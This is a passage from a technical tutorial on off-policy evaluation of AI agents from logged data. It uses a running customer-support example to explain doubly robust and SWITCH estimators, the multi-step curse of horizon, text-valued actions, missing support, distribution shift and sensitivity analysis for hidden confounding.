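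With a log of 10,000 complaints, the standard error in the example is about 0.005. If the outcome model is off by 0.03 everywhere, the direct estimate is wrong by six standard errors. If the propensities are also off by 3%, the doubly robust estimate is wrong by 0.0009, less than a fifth of a standard error.

*Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (2016) developed the general theory, which combines cross-fitting with formulas that are insensitive to small errors in the fitted parts (Neyman orthogonality). *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (2025) uses the same result to get valid confidence intervals from models that converge slowly.

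*An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) reports a simulation in which cross-fitting and the doubly robust correction both improved the coverage of 95% intervals. Over 10,000 simulated datasets, the intervals of the cross-fitted doubly robust estimator contained the true value 94.5% of the time, compared with 91.1% without cross-fitting. Coverage was only 83.4% for the direct method with cross-fitting, because its bias was about as large as its standard deviation.

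### Extreme weights

A correct outcome model does not guarantee a precise estimate. If the propensities are correct and the target policy always takes the same action in a given context, the variance is

Var(V̂_DR) = (1/n) { Var[q] + E[σ² / π₀] + E[Δ² (1 − π₀) / π₀] }

where every quantity refers to the target policy's action and σ² is the variance of outcomes among cases with the same context and action. A better model reduces only the last term. For plain reweighting, q replaces Δ in that term.

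In the support example, the standard error is 0.022 with plain reweighting, 0.0159 with the model that lumps complex complaints together, and 0.0154 with a perfect model. Self-normalised weighting gives 0.0156 without a model. The model adds little beyond self-normalisation here because satisfaction is similar for the two actions the rule would take, at 0.9 and 0.7. It would help more if outcomes varied widely between contexts in ways the model could predict.

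The middle term becomes large when weights are extreme. In the earlier fraud example, where fraud makes up 1% of complaints and the agent almost never escalates it, the standard error is about 0.048 even with a perfect model, three times as large as in the original example. In the rare log that contains an escalated fraud complaint, the residual from the predicted 0.7 would be 0.3 or −0.7. It would get a weight of 1,000, moving the estimate from 0.82 to about 1.12 or 0.12.

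The direct method has no such term, which helps explain how it could match the doubly robust estimator on language-model responses, as Landesberg and Narayan found. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, proposed using each method where it works best. Their SWITCH estimator relies on weighting for actions whose weight is at most a threshold τ, and on the model for the rest:

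V̂_SWITCH = (1/n) Σᵢ [ wᵢ rᵢ · 1(wᵢ ≤ τ) + Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) q̂(xᵢ, a) · 1(w(xᵢ, a) > τ) ]

Here 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Setting q̂ to zero gives the version of clipping that Bottou and colleagues used. In the fraud example, with a threshold of 100, a model that predicts 0.5 instead of 0.7 for escalated fraud complaints would bias the estimate by only 0.002. A variant called SWITCH-DR replaces the weighted part with a doubly robust one.

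Wang and colleagues choose the τ that minimises the estimated variance plus a worst-case squared bias, which assumes that the model is as wrong as possible. If the model were used only for the fraud complaints, the worst-case squared bias would be 0.01² = 0.0001. If the log contained an escalated fraud complaint with a satisfied customer, the estimated variance of plain weighting would be about 1, so the rule would use the model for fraud complaints. Using the model for all the complex complaints would raise the worst-case squared bias to 0.4² = 0.16, far more than it would reduce the variance, so the rule would keep weighting those.

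On ten classification datasets, SWITCH-DR was more accurate overall than the direct method, plain reweighting, the ordinary doubly robust estimator and two kinds of clipping. Its advantage grew when the researchers added noise to the outcomes.

Wang and colleagues also proved that if contexts rarely repeat and nothing guarantees a good outcome model, no estimator can improve on plain reweighting by more than a constant factor in the worst case. This result no longer holds when there is no context and the analyst can average the outcomes of each action. *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) proves that SWITCH, with a suitable choice of which actions to weight, is optimal up to a constant factor in that setting.

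*Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage* (Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues, 2019) instead reduces the weights on the residuals. One of its rules is ordinary clipping, which replaces each weight w with min(λ, w). Clipping distorts the estimate less here than in plain reweighting, because it discards part of a residual rather than part of an outcome. In the support example, capping the weights at 1.5 lowers the plain estimate from 0.82 to 0.75, but lowers the doubly robust estimate only to 0.80, even with the model that predicts 0.5.

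Their other rule replaces w with λw / (w² + λ). With λ = 100, a weight of 2 becomes 1.92, a weight of 10 becomes 5, and a weight of 1,000 becomes 0.1, so the records with the largest weights have almost no influence. Su and colleagues derived this rule from an error bound that gets tighter as the outcome model improves, whereas clipping follows from a bound that assumes nothing about the model's quality. Neither rule was consistently better in tests under 108 conditions, so Su and colleagues recommend using the data to choose between them.

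### Fitting the model to reduce variance

In a doubly robust estimator, the outcome model often serves mainly to reduce variance. Farajtabar and colleagues therefore choose the model that minimises the estimator's variance, whereas analysts usually fit the model to predict outcomes accurately. They call the resulting estimator "more robust doubly robust" and also derive a version for agents that act over many steps.

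For a target policy that always takes the same action in a given context, the method is a weighted regression on the records that match the policy. To predict that policy's outcomes accurately, one would weight each record by 1/p, where p is the propensity. This method instead uses (1 − p)/p², which gives more weight to rare actions. In the support example, an escalated complex complaint counts about 16 times as much as a resolved simple one, compared with 1.8 times under 1/p weights.

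Suppose the model had to predict the same number for every complaint. With weights of 1/p, that number would be 0.82, which is the target policy's value and the baseline that self-normalisation implicitly uses. With the new weights, it would be 0.73, the best baseline.

In tests by Farajtabar and colleagues, the method usually beat the ordinary doubly robust estimator. The improvement was greatest on a handwritten-digit dataset, where the logging policy was very different from the target policy and the typical error fell from 0.044 to 0.019. Jeunen later adapted the idea to A/B tests, so that the model concentrates on cases where the two policies disagree.

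Su and colleagues got a less favourable result. Across their 108 conditions, this way of fitting the model was never significantly better than all the alternatives when they left the weights unchanged. When they shrank the weights, it was as good as the best alternative in only 18 conditions, compared with 62 for a model fitted with squared importance weights. Shrinking the weights changed which fitting method worked best, so an analyst who shrinks them should compare outcome models again using the shrunken weights.

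## Agents that act over many steps

The estimators so far assume no spillover between decisions. That assumption fails in the support example if escalations lengthen the staff's queue. Decisions are linked even more directly when an agent browses websites or repairs software, because each action determines what the agent sees next. The usual solution is to treat a whole episode as one case, such as a shift in which the support agent handles twenty complaints. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations, actions and outcomes in an episode.

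### From one weight to a product of weights

Let oₜ be what the agent observes at step t. The history hₜ contains oₜ and all the earlier observations, actions and outcomes, and it serves as the context for that step. A policy π produces a particular trajectory τ of T steps with probability

P_π(τ) = Πₜ p(oₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁) · π(aₜ | hₜ) · p(rₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

The first and last factors describe the environment, such as which complaints arrive and how customers react. An analyst rarely knows them, but they are the same for the target policy and the logging policy, so they cancel:

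P_π(τ) / P_π₀(τ) = Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) / π₀(aₜ | hₜ) = w₁ · w₂ · … · w_T

The weight of a trajectory is therefore the product of the ordinary importance weights of its steps. The usual conditions must hold at every step: overlap, correct propensities, and a logging policy that chose its actions from the logged history alone.

Write Wₜ for the product of the first t weights. The trajectory-level estimator multiplies the total outcome of each episode by the full product:

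V̂_traj = (1/n) Σᵢ W_{i,T} (r_{i,1} + … + r_{i,T})

The per-decision estimator weights each outcome only by the decisions that came before it or produced it:

V̂_PD = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ W_{i,t} r_{i,t}

What the agent does with the fourth customer can't affect whether the third is satisfied. The later weights average 1 whatever happened earlier, so dropping them from the third customer's term removes noise without adding bias. When a task has a single outcome at the end, such as whether repaired software passes its tests, there are no later weights to drop, so the two estimators are identical.

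### How fast the variance grows

For the rule that resolves simple complaints and escalates complex ones, the squared weight of a single decision averages 0.54 × 1.11² + 0.2 × 2² = 1.47. If the complaints in a shift are independent of each other, the average squared weight of a trajectory is 1.47 multiplied by itself once per step. For 10,000 trajectories this gives:

| Steps | Average squared weight | Trajectories that match the rule throughout | Effective sample size |
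| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.47 | 7,400 | 6,800 |
| 5 | 6.8 | 2,200 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 46 | 490 | 220 |
| 20 | 2,100 | 24 | 5 |

The agent follows the rule in 74% of single decisions but throughout only 0.24% of twenty-step shifts. The weights of the 24 matching shifts also vary widely, so that one with four complex complaints has a weight of 86 and one with ten has a weight of about 2,900.

Suppose the queue has no effect after all, so the rule's true satisfaction rate is still 0.82. With 10,000 shifts, the standard error is 0.37 for the trajectory-level estimator and 0.077 for the per-decision one. Self-normalising the per-decision estimator, which here means dividing by the sum of the weights at each step, reduces its standard error to roughly 0.017. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) describes this version as the most practical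 of the pure weighting methods. Yet an analyst who knew that the queue had no effect could treat the log as 200,000 separate complaints and get a standard error of 0.0011.

Checking that the weights average about 1 also becomes less useful. The average weight of 10,000 twenty-step trajectories has a standard error of 0.46, so even an average of 0.5 would be only weak evidence of a problem.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) named this problem the "curse of horizon" in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*. At fifty steps, the average squared weight in the example is about 200 million. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, cites the curse of horizon as an obstacle to evaluating coding agents. The agents in that study took up to fifty steps per task.

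### Fitted Q evaluation

The direct method also extends to trajectories. Let Qₜ(s, a) be the average total outcome from step t onwards if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the target policy. A state is a summary of the situation, such as the kind of complaint and the length of the queue. The function satisfies a recursion, the Bellman equation:

Qₜ(s, a) = E[ rₜ + Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) | s, a ], where Vₜ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Qₜ(s, a)

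Fitted Q evaluation works through this recursion backwards:

1. Fit a model that predicts the outcome of the last step from its state and action.
2. Average the predictions over the target policy's actions, which gives an estimated value for each logged state at that step.
3. Go back one step, add the estimated value of the next state to each logged outcome, and fit a model that predicts the sum.
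4. Repeat until the first step, then average the estimated values of the logged first states.

In the shift example, a longer queue lowers the estimate by lowering the last customer's predicted satisfaction. Suppose that prediction is 0.82 after a short queue and 0.78 after a long one. If the agent satisfies the nineteenth customer by escalating, and this makes the queue long, the decision scores 1 + 0.78 = 1.78. It would have scored 1.82 if the queue had stayed short.

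This method uses no importance weights, so it avoids the extreme values those weights can reach over many steps. Instead, it requires the state to contain everything from the past that affects the future (the Markov property). The model must also be able to represent the right answer at every step, because each fit uses the previous fit's predictions and inherits their errors. Jiang and Li distrust such estimates for real problems with many states, writing that "every assumption made in evaluation decreases the credibility of the value estimate".

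An agent with memory can satisfy the Markov property only if the state includes everything the agent remembers. For a language-model agent, that means the whole transcript. Transcripts almost never repeat, so the estimate depends on how well the model that produces it generalises from one transcript to another.

### The sequential doubly robust estimator

Jiang and Li noticed that each step of a trajectory looks like a single decision whose outcome is rₜ plus an estimate for the rest of the episode. They therefore applied the one-step doubly robust formula at every step, starting from the end with D_{T+1} = 0:

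Dₜ = V̂ₜ(sₜ) + wₜ [ rₜ + Dₜ₊₁ − Q̂ₜ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The estimate is the average of D₁ over all trajectories. It is unbiased if the conditions for the one-step version hold at every step. The state can be the full history, so memory and partial observation do not invalidate the estimate.

The estimate is still noisy because the formula, written out in full, multiplies the residual at step t by the long product Wₜ. In the shift example, even a perfect Q̂ gives a standard error of 0.016, barely better than self-normalised weighting without a model. The remaining error comes from chance differences between customers, which no model predicts and which Wₜ magnifies. Jiang and Li proved that no unbiased estimator can do better when the state is the whole history and the analyst knows nothing else about the environment. Their proof covers discrete observations and actions, with the outcome arriving at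 the end.

The gain over plain weighting can still be large, because plain weighting also magnifies the outcomes themselves. On a standard simulated driving task with 100 steps, Jiang and Li's estimator beat both plain and self-normalised weighting for all four target policies they tried. It usually beat both even with a constant guess at each step in place of Q̂.

Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, self-normalised the weights in this estimator, which adds a small bias towards the logging policy's value. With a single trajectory, the estimator estimates the logging policy's value rather than the target policy's, and it moves towards the target policy's value as the log grows. An estimate close to the current agent's score may therefore mean only that the log is too small.

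Thomas and Brunskill also proposed MAGIC, which blends several estimates. Each estimate uses weighting for the early steps and a fitted model for the rest, switching at a different step. MAGIC chooses the mixture with the lowest estimated squared error. In their simulations, it often reduced the squared error by orders of magnitude. It still relies on the model's assumptions for the part of the episode that the model covers.

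### Counting visits to states

Liu and colleagues give an example in which multiplying the weights from every step is unnecessary. An agent moves around a circle of positions. If the logging policy steps clockwise 80% of the time and the target policy steps anticlockwise 80% of the time, the average squared weight is 3.25 for one step and about 17 billion for the product of twenty. But in the long run both policies visit every position equally often, so an analyst estimating the average outcome needs to correct only for the action taken at each position. That weight is either 4 or 0.25, however long the episode is.

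In general, the two policies visit states with different frequencies, and the weight of a logged step becomes

[ d_π(s) / d_π₀(s) ] · [ π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ]

where d_π(s) is the share of time that policy π spends in state s. Suppose the staff's queue is long 20% of the time under the current agent but would be long 40% of the time under the new rule. The visit ratio is then 2 for a long queue and 0.75 for a short one, so an escalated complex complaint gets a weight of 4 or 1.5 instead of 2.

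The log shows how often the current agent visits each state, but not how often the target policy would. Liu and colleagues estimate the ratio of the target policy's visit frequency to the current agent's. They use the condition that a state's ratio must equal the average, over the logged steps that led into it, of the previous state's ratio times the weight of the action. A given state may appear only once in a log, so this condition can't be checked one state at a time. Their method multiplies the violations by each of many test functions, averages the results over the log, and chooses the ratios that bring the worst average as close to zero as possible.

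*Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) combines visit ratios with a Q function in a cross-fitted, doubly robust estimator. In the shift example, if the queue has no effect, every visit ratio is 1 and the standard error is again about 0.0011. This is a fifteenth of the sequential doubly robust estimator's standard error with a perfect model.

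This improvement comes entirely from the Markov property. Kallus and Uehara proved that with this property and bounded visit ratios, the lowest achievable variance grows no faster than the square of the number of steps. Without the property, the variance of any estimator grows exponentially, as long as the policies keep differing and outcomes keep varying. Treating the whole history as the state satisfies the property but doesn't reduce the variance. Each history can arise in only one way, so the ratio of visits to it equals the product of action weights that the method was meant to avoid.

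### Memory, partial observation and learned simulators

A support agent can only infer a customer's patience from their messages. Reinforcement-learning researchers call such a problem partially observable. The latest message does not contain everything relevant, so an agent does better if it remembers the earlier ones.

*Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs* (Zhang and Jiang, 2025) uses a simple example to show that memory can also make a policy hard to evaluate from logs. In a version with twenty steps, the logging policy chooses left or right by coin flip at each step, and only the last choice affects the score, with 1 for left and 0 for right. One target policy always goes left. Another does the same unless its first nineteen choices were all left, in which case it goes right on the last step. Their values are 1 and 0, but an evaluator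 can distinguish them only if the log contains a trajectory that starts with nineteen lefts, which happens about once in 500,000 trajectories.

The environment in this example is trivial and could be fully known. Evaluation is still hard because importance weighting, fitted Q evaluation and visit ratios all query the target policy only on logged histories. Zhang and Jiang prove that any method with this restriction can need exponentially many trajectories to evaluate a policy with memory.

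A learned simulator avoids the restriction. The analyst fits a model that predicts the next observation from the history and the action, runs the target policy in it for many simulated episodes, and uses the average outcome as the estimate. In the left-right example, one simulated episode per policy would be enough.

Zhang and Jiang show that the required number of trajectories then grows only polynomially with the number of steps, under several conditions. The candidate models must include the true environment, the logged histories must cover the possible hidden states well enough, and each observation must carry enough information about the current hidden state. If the hidden state shows only in later observations, as a customer's patience might, their guarantee requires a logging policy without memory. Logs from language-model agents usually don't meet that requirement. Zhang and Jiang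 leave open the case where the hidden state shows only later and the logging policy has memory, and they conjecture that it is intractable.

Simulators also accumulate errors, since one unrealistic reply changes everything that follows. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, try to limit this by generating each observation as a whole rather than word by word, though errors can still carry over from step to step. Frauen and colleagues list evaluating multi-step language-model agents from logs as an open problem, partly because retrieved documents and tool outputs sit between the agent's actions and the final outcome.

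### When the action is text

The support agent in the example has two actions, but a real agent writes messages and commands, which a language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its importance weight is also a product, as *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) sets out. If each token's weight has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the tokens are independent, the average squared weight is 1.01 per token and about 20 for a 300-token reply. One such reply reduces precision as much as eight of the support agent's two-way decisions.

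Much of this variation doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose the current agent opens its messages with "Hello" 90% of the time and "Hi" otherwise, and the new version differs only in reversing these proportions. Weighting by the exact text gives "Hello" messages a weight of 0.11 and "Hi" messages a weight of 9, so the average squared weight is 8.1. If customers don't care which greeting they get, the weighting can leave the greeting out, and every weight is then 1.

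Overlap is also poor because, as Gonuguntla points out, the logging model gives almost no probability to most of the text another model would write. When a different model took over early in a coding task, its first command usually differed from the original model's.

Researchers who train language models on previously generated text face the same products of probability ratios and have found ways to control them. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) takes the geometric mean of the token ratios, because changes in a few tokens could otherwise swing the weight of a whole response. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent* (2025) computes weights for each turn of a conversation. These methods are meant to stabilize training and do not necessarily give unbiased estimates of a policy's value. For example, *VESPO* (2026) notes that averaging over length gives a short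 and a long response the same weight if their tokens have similar ratios, although their true weights differ.

The probabilities can also be slightly wrong. *Advantage Matching* (2026) reports that the average whole-trajectory weight moved away from 1 during training, and attributes this to a mismatch between the model being trained and the policy that generated the text.

### Weighting by a coarser description of the action

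If only part of an action matters, an analyst can weight by that part. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, describe each action by features e, such as a film's genre or, for an agent, the tool it called. The features can also be an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar actions close together. The weight is then

w(x, e) = p(e | x, π) / p(e | x, π₀), where p(e | x, π) = Σₐ p(e | x, a) π(a | x)

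For text, the sum covers all the wordings that lead to the same description. *Sample What You Say* (2026) uses the same kind of sum in training and shows that differences among equivalent wordings change the variance of an update but not its average. An analyst can't list every wording, but can sample many responses to the same context and count how often the model calls each tool.

With no hidden confounding and correct probabilities, the estimator is unbiased under two conditions:

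- The logging policy sometimes produces every description that the target policy might produce.
- The action affects the outcome only through its description.

The first condition is weaker than ordinary overlap. In a small example by Saito and Joachims, the logging policy never takes one action that the target policy takes 20% of the time, and another action has a weight of 4. Other logged actions share the same descriptions, so the weights based on descriptions are all defined and none is above 1.5.

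The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose that when the current agent escalates a complex complaint, it writes a careful handover note half the time and a terse one the other half. It satisfies 80% of customers in the first case and 60% in the second. The new version escalates every complex complaint with a terse note and resolves the simple ones as before, so its true value is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78. Weighting by the tool called treats both notes as the same action, so the estimate converges to 0.82.

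Saito and Joachims show that this bias depends on how much the action still varies within a description, how much that variation affects the outcome, and how differently the two policies choose among the actions the description covers. Adding the length of the note to the description would remove the bias here but increase the variance. They suggest leaving out less relevant features when the reduction in variance outweighs the added bias.

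Choosing the features is difficult in practice, so *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) instead takes them from the internal layers of a fitted outcome model. For service agents, *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible starting point by dividing an action into its mode (staying silent, asking, assisting or acting), its content and its delivery. The mode alone would be too coarse for many purposes, since refunding the right amount and refunding the wrong amount both count as "acting".

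The second condition is stricter over many steps, because the description must also capture how the action affects what happens next. A greeting may not change a customer's satisfaction directly, but it stays in the transcript, which both the customer and the agent read before their next turn. The weights also still multiply, and the figure of 2,100 for a twenty-step shift already assumes the coarsest useful description, in which the agent either resolves a complaint or escalates it.

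## Failure under distribution shift and hidden causes

An off-policy estimate can be wrong by many times its stated margin of error when one of its assumptions fails. In the support example, the new rule resolves simple complaints and escalates complex ones, and its estimate is 0.82. That estimate can be wrong if the log lacks some of the rule's actions, if complaints or their outcomes later change, or if something unrecorded influenced the agent's choices. It can also be wrong if the rule itself changes how long customers wait or how they describe their problems.

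### Actions missing from the log

If the agent had never escalated a complex complaint, reweighting would give 0.54 instead of 0.82. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that the estimate falls short by the amount that actions missing from the log contribute to the target policy's average outcome, which here is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

The gap can't be detected from the standard error, which falls from 0.022 to 0.018 for 1,000 complaints because actions missing from the log add no randomness. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.51 to 0.57. The gap does show up in the average weight, which is 0.6. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the average weight's expected shortfall from 1 equals the share of the target policy's decisions that go to missing actions. Small gaps are harder to detect this way. The average weight of 1,000 records has a standard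 error of about 0.02, so a gap of 3% could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

The true value could be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.94, the same range as when clipping discards these records. Plain reweighting gives 0.54 if the analyst counts satisfied customers, and 0.94 if the analyst counts dissatisfied ones and subtracts the result from 1.

One repair is to forbid the missing actions. The rule would then have to resolve complex complaints too, and its value would fall to 0.66. Another is to rely on the outcome model for the missing actions, as a doubly robust estimator does, but the model's predictions for them can be far off. Among simple complaints, escalation lowers satisfaction by ten points. A model that applied the same drop to complex complaints would predict 0.2 for escalating them, and the rule's estimated value would be 0.62.

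Sachdeva and colleagues prefer to limit how often a new policy may take unsupported actions. If the limit were 10% of all decisions, the company could consider a rule that escalates a quarter of the complex complaints. The rule's value must lie between 0.63 and 0.73, a much narrower range. In their tests on images and credit-card records, policies trained under such a limit did well no matter how much support was missing. Policies trained with doubly robust estimates also did well until the researchers hid some of the input features from the outcome model.

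A two-stage system can lose support when its first stage changes. Many recommender systems first pick a short list of candidates from a large catalogue and then choose from that list. A new candidate generator adds items that the old system could not have shown. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Candidate Generators in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to adjust the weights. The simpler method calculates them as if the target policy chose only from items on both lists. The second method groups each new item with similar old ones and weights by the group's probability, so that the old items act as proxies.

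The proxy method needs an outcome model that predicts how a new item's outcome differs from its proxy's, even if the model's predictions for new items are themselves inaccurate. To test both methods, the researchers removed 40 of the 80 products from a fashion retailer's log and estimated the value of a policy that could choose from all 80. Using proxies cut the squared error of the ordinary doubly robust estimator by 71%, compared with 68% for the simpler method.

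Tamano (2025), in *DOLCE*, looks for support in the past. An action may never occur in the current context and still occur sometimes among cases with the same earlier context. For an earlier context x′, the weight is

w(x′, a) = E[π(a | x) | x′] / P(a | x′)

Each record's weight is how often the target policy would take action a among cases with the same history, divided by how often the logging policy took it. Suppose a customer's history doesn't predict the kind of complaint they have today. The logging policy is an agent that never escalates complex complaints but escalates 6% of all complaints, and the target policy is a rule that would escalate 40%. Every escalated record therefore gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.06 = 6.7, although all of these records are simple complaints.

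These weights multiply the errors of an outcome model, as in any doubly robust estimator. If the model underestimates escalation by 0.2 for both kinds of complaint, its errors on simple complaints correct the estimate to 0.82. If the model is right about simple complaints and wrong about complex ones, the log contains no errors to correct it with, so the model that predicts 0.2 for escalated complex complaints would still give 0.62. Tamano's method requires the model's error to be the same for all current contexts with a given history and action, which can't be checked from the log for actions it lacks.

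In Tamano's simulations, the method stayed accurate as the share of cases with missing actions rose, and its 95% intervals kept close to their stated coverage, while those of the standard methods lost coverage. But the main simulations were built to satisfy the method's conditions. In a test on 16,043 intensive-care stays, all four estimators gave 0.953 or 0.954. The true value was unknown, and missing support was probably a minor problem, since the effective sample size was 13,676.

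### A different mix of cases

A rule's value also depends on the mix of complaints it handles. If complex complaints rise from 40% to 70% of the total, the new rule's value falls from 0.82 to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.76. The current agent's value falls further, from 0.734 to 0.617, so the new rule's advantage grows. A change in the mix can also reverse a ranking. Resolving everything beats escalating everything only when more than 80% of complaints are simple.

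The analyst can correct for this by giving each record a second weight, the density ratio. This is the share of cases with that context in the new period, divided by their share in the log. The ratio is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 for simple complaints and 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75 for complex ones. The total weight is then 0.56 for a resolved simple complaint and 3.5 for an escalated complex one. The 486 satisfied customers in the first group count as 270 and the 140 in the second count as 490, which gives 0.76.

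The correction costs precision. The standard error rises from 0.022 to 0.036, and the effective sample size falls from 682 to 382.

Kato, Uehara and Yasui (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift*, combine the density ratio ρ with an outcome model:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ ρ(xᵢ) wᵢ (rᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) + (1/m) Σⱼ Σₐ π(a | zⱼ) q̂(zⱼ, a)

Here z₁ to z_m are contexts from the new period, which need no recorded actions or outcomes. The second sum applies the direct method to the new cases, and the first uses old records to correct it. The estimate is consistent if either the outcome model or the product ρw is correct. Recording exact propensities no longer guarantees that ρw is correct, because the analyst still has to estimate ρ, which is hard when contexts contain free text.

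If the shift is large, reweighting the logged records can put most of the weight on a few of them. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (2024) instead fits the outcome model with a form of regression designed to limit errors far from the logged cases, and reports that this helps most when shifts are large.

A company can usually detect a change in the mix of recorded contexts within days, because it can compare them without waiting for outcomes. But the density ratio corrects only for changes in recorded features. If complex complaints start to involve more money and the log doesn't record the amount, the share of complex complaints could stay the same while their outcomes get worse.

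### Outcomes that change over time

If new products made complex complaints harder for the staff, escalation might satisfy 50% of those customers instead of 70%. The rule's value would then be 0.74. The analyst can detect earlier changes of this kind by splitting the log by week, but can't use the log to detect a change that begins after the last record.

One approach is to estimate the policy's value for each past week, fit a trend and extend it. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, point out that each week has few records and that a trend fitted to week numbers alone often predicts badly. They instead rely on patterns that repeat. Suppose escalation satisfies 70% of customers with complex complaints on weekdays but 50% at weekends, when fewer staff work. A plain estimate for the whole week would be 0.80, but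 the value on a Saturday is 0.74.

To evaluate the rule for next Saturday, their estimator multiplies the weight of each record at time t by

1{φ(t) = φ(t′)} / p(φ(t′))

where t′ is the target time, φ labels each time as a weekday or weekend, and p is the share of records with that label. Weekend records get an extra weight of 3.5 and weekday records get zero. An outcome model fitted to the whole log then adjusts for other changes between the logged weekends and the coming one. The remaining bias is the part of those changes that the model fails to predict. If escalation had become 0.2 worse since the logged weekends and the model predicted no change, the estimate would be 0.08 too high.

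The analyst chooses φ. Narrower labels, such as Saturdays in December, match the target time more closely but leave fewer records. This method beat older ones on simulated and real recommendation data, but it helps little with a change that has no precedent, such as a new product launch.

### Worst-case values and their cost

When nobody can say how conditions will change, the analyst can report the lowest value the policy would have after any change up to a certain size. Kallus, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, measure the size of a change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a radius δ, the worst-case value is

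V_δ(π) = min E₁[R], over all environments P₁ with KL(P₁ ‖ P₀) ≤ δ

where P₀ is the environment that produced the log and R is the outcome under policy π. Both the mix of cases and their outcomes may change. Searching through every possible environment would be impossible, but the minimum equals

max over α > 0 of −α log E₀[exp(−R/α)] − αδ

which involves only one unknown number, α, and an average that the analyst can estimate from the log by reweighting. Kallus and colleagues developed a doubly robust version for logs without recorded propensities.

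In the example, a radius of 0.01 lowers the rule's value from 0.82 to 0.76. *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (Blanchet, Si and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of reduction the price of robustness and compares it to an insurance premium. It suggests choosing the largest radius for which the company can accept the reduction. An analyst with data from several places or periods can instead base the radius on how much those data differ, as the paper does with voting records from different cities in Michigan.

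Realistic changes can require a large radius. The move from 40% to 70% complex complaints has a divergence of 0.18. The worst-case value at that radius is 0.56, while the rule's actual value after the move is 0.76. The bound is much lower because it allows for any change of the same size, including one that specifically makes the rule's successes rarer.

Worst-case values also do little to help a company choose between policies when outcomes are yes or no. A policy's worst-case value then depends only on its ordinary value, so every policy's score falls but the ranking stays the same.

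A KL bound also leaves out kinds of cases that never occurred in the log, however large the radius. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Shen, Xu and Zavlanos, 2023) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far cases would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A Wasserstein bound can include new cases that resemble old ones, but it usually takes more computation, and the analyst has to define what counts as similar.

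### Hidden confounding

Suppose the agent tended to escalate complex complaints from patient customers and handle those from angry customers itself, and the log doesn't record the customer's mood. The 70% satisfaction rate after escalation would overstate how well escalation works for complex complaints in general. The weights would look normal, because the recorded propensities would still match how often the agent escalated each kind of complaint. More data would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this bias.

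An analyst can't detect this problem from the log alone, but can calculate how severe it would have to be to change a conclusion. Frauen and colleagues recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis for language model logs, where the prompt and other recorded context may not explain how a router chose a model.

A common version limits how far the true propensity e*, which may depend on the hidden factor, can differ from the recorded propensity e:

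1/Γ ≤ [e* / (1 − e*)] / [e / (1 − e)] ≤ Γ

If Γ = 1, there is no hidden confounding. If Γ = 2, the hidden factor can at most double or halve the odds of the action. The recorded propensity for escalating a complex complaint is 0.5, so the true one lies between 1/3 and 2/3. The correct weight for each of these records is between 1.5 and 3 instead of exactly 2.

The 200 escalated complex complaints still represent all 400 complex complaints, so their weights must add up to 400. The satisfaction rate is at its lowest possible value when the 60 dissatisfied customers have the maximum weight of 3, for a total of 180. This leaves 220 for the 140 satisfied customers, and the rate is 220 / 400 = 0.55. The rate is at its highest possible value when the dissatisfied customers have a weight of 1.5, for a total of 90. This leaves 310 for the satisfied customers, and the rate is 310 / 400 = 0.775.

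The same calculation for resolved simple complaints gives a range from 0.89 to 0.905. It is narrower because the agent resolved 90% of these complaints anyway, so few outcomes are missing. The rule's value lies between 0.6 × 0.89 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.754 and 0.6 × 0.905 + 0.4 × 0.775 = 0.853. Other values of Γ give these ranges, before sampling error:

| Γ | True propensity of escalating a complex complaint | Value of the new rule |
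| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.787 to 0.842 |
| 2 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.754 to 0.853 |
| 3 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.715 to 0.864 |

The current agent's value of 0.734 is a plain average of recorded outcomes, so a hidden factor can't bias it. The new rule therefore beats the current agent for any Γ up to about 2.3.

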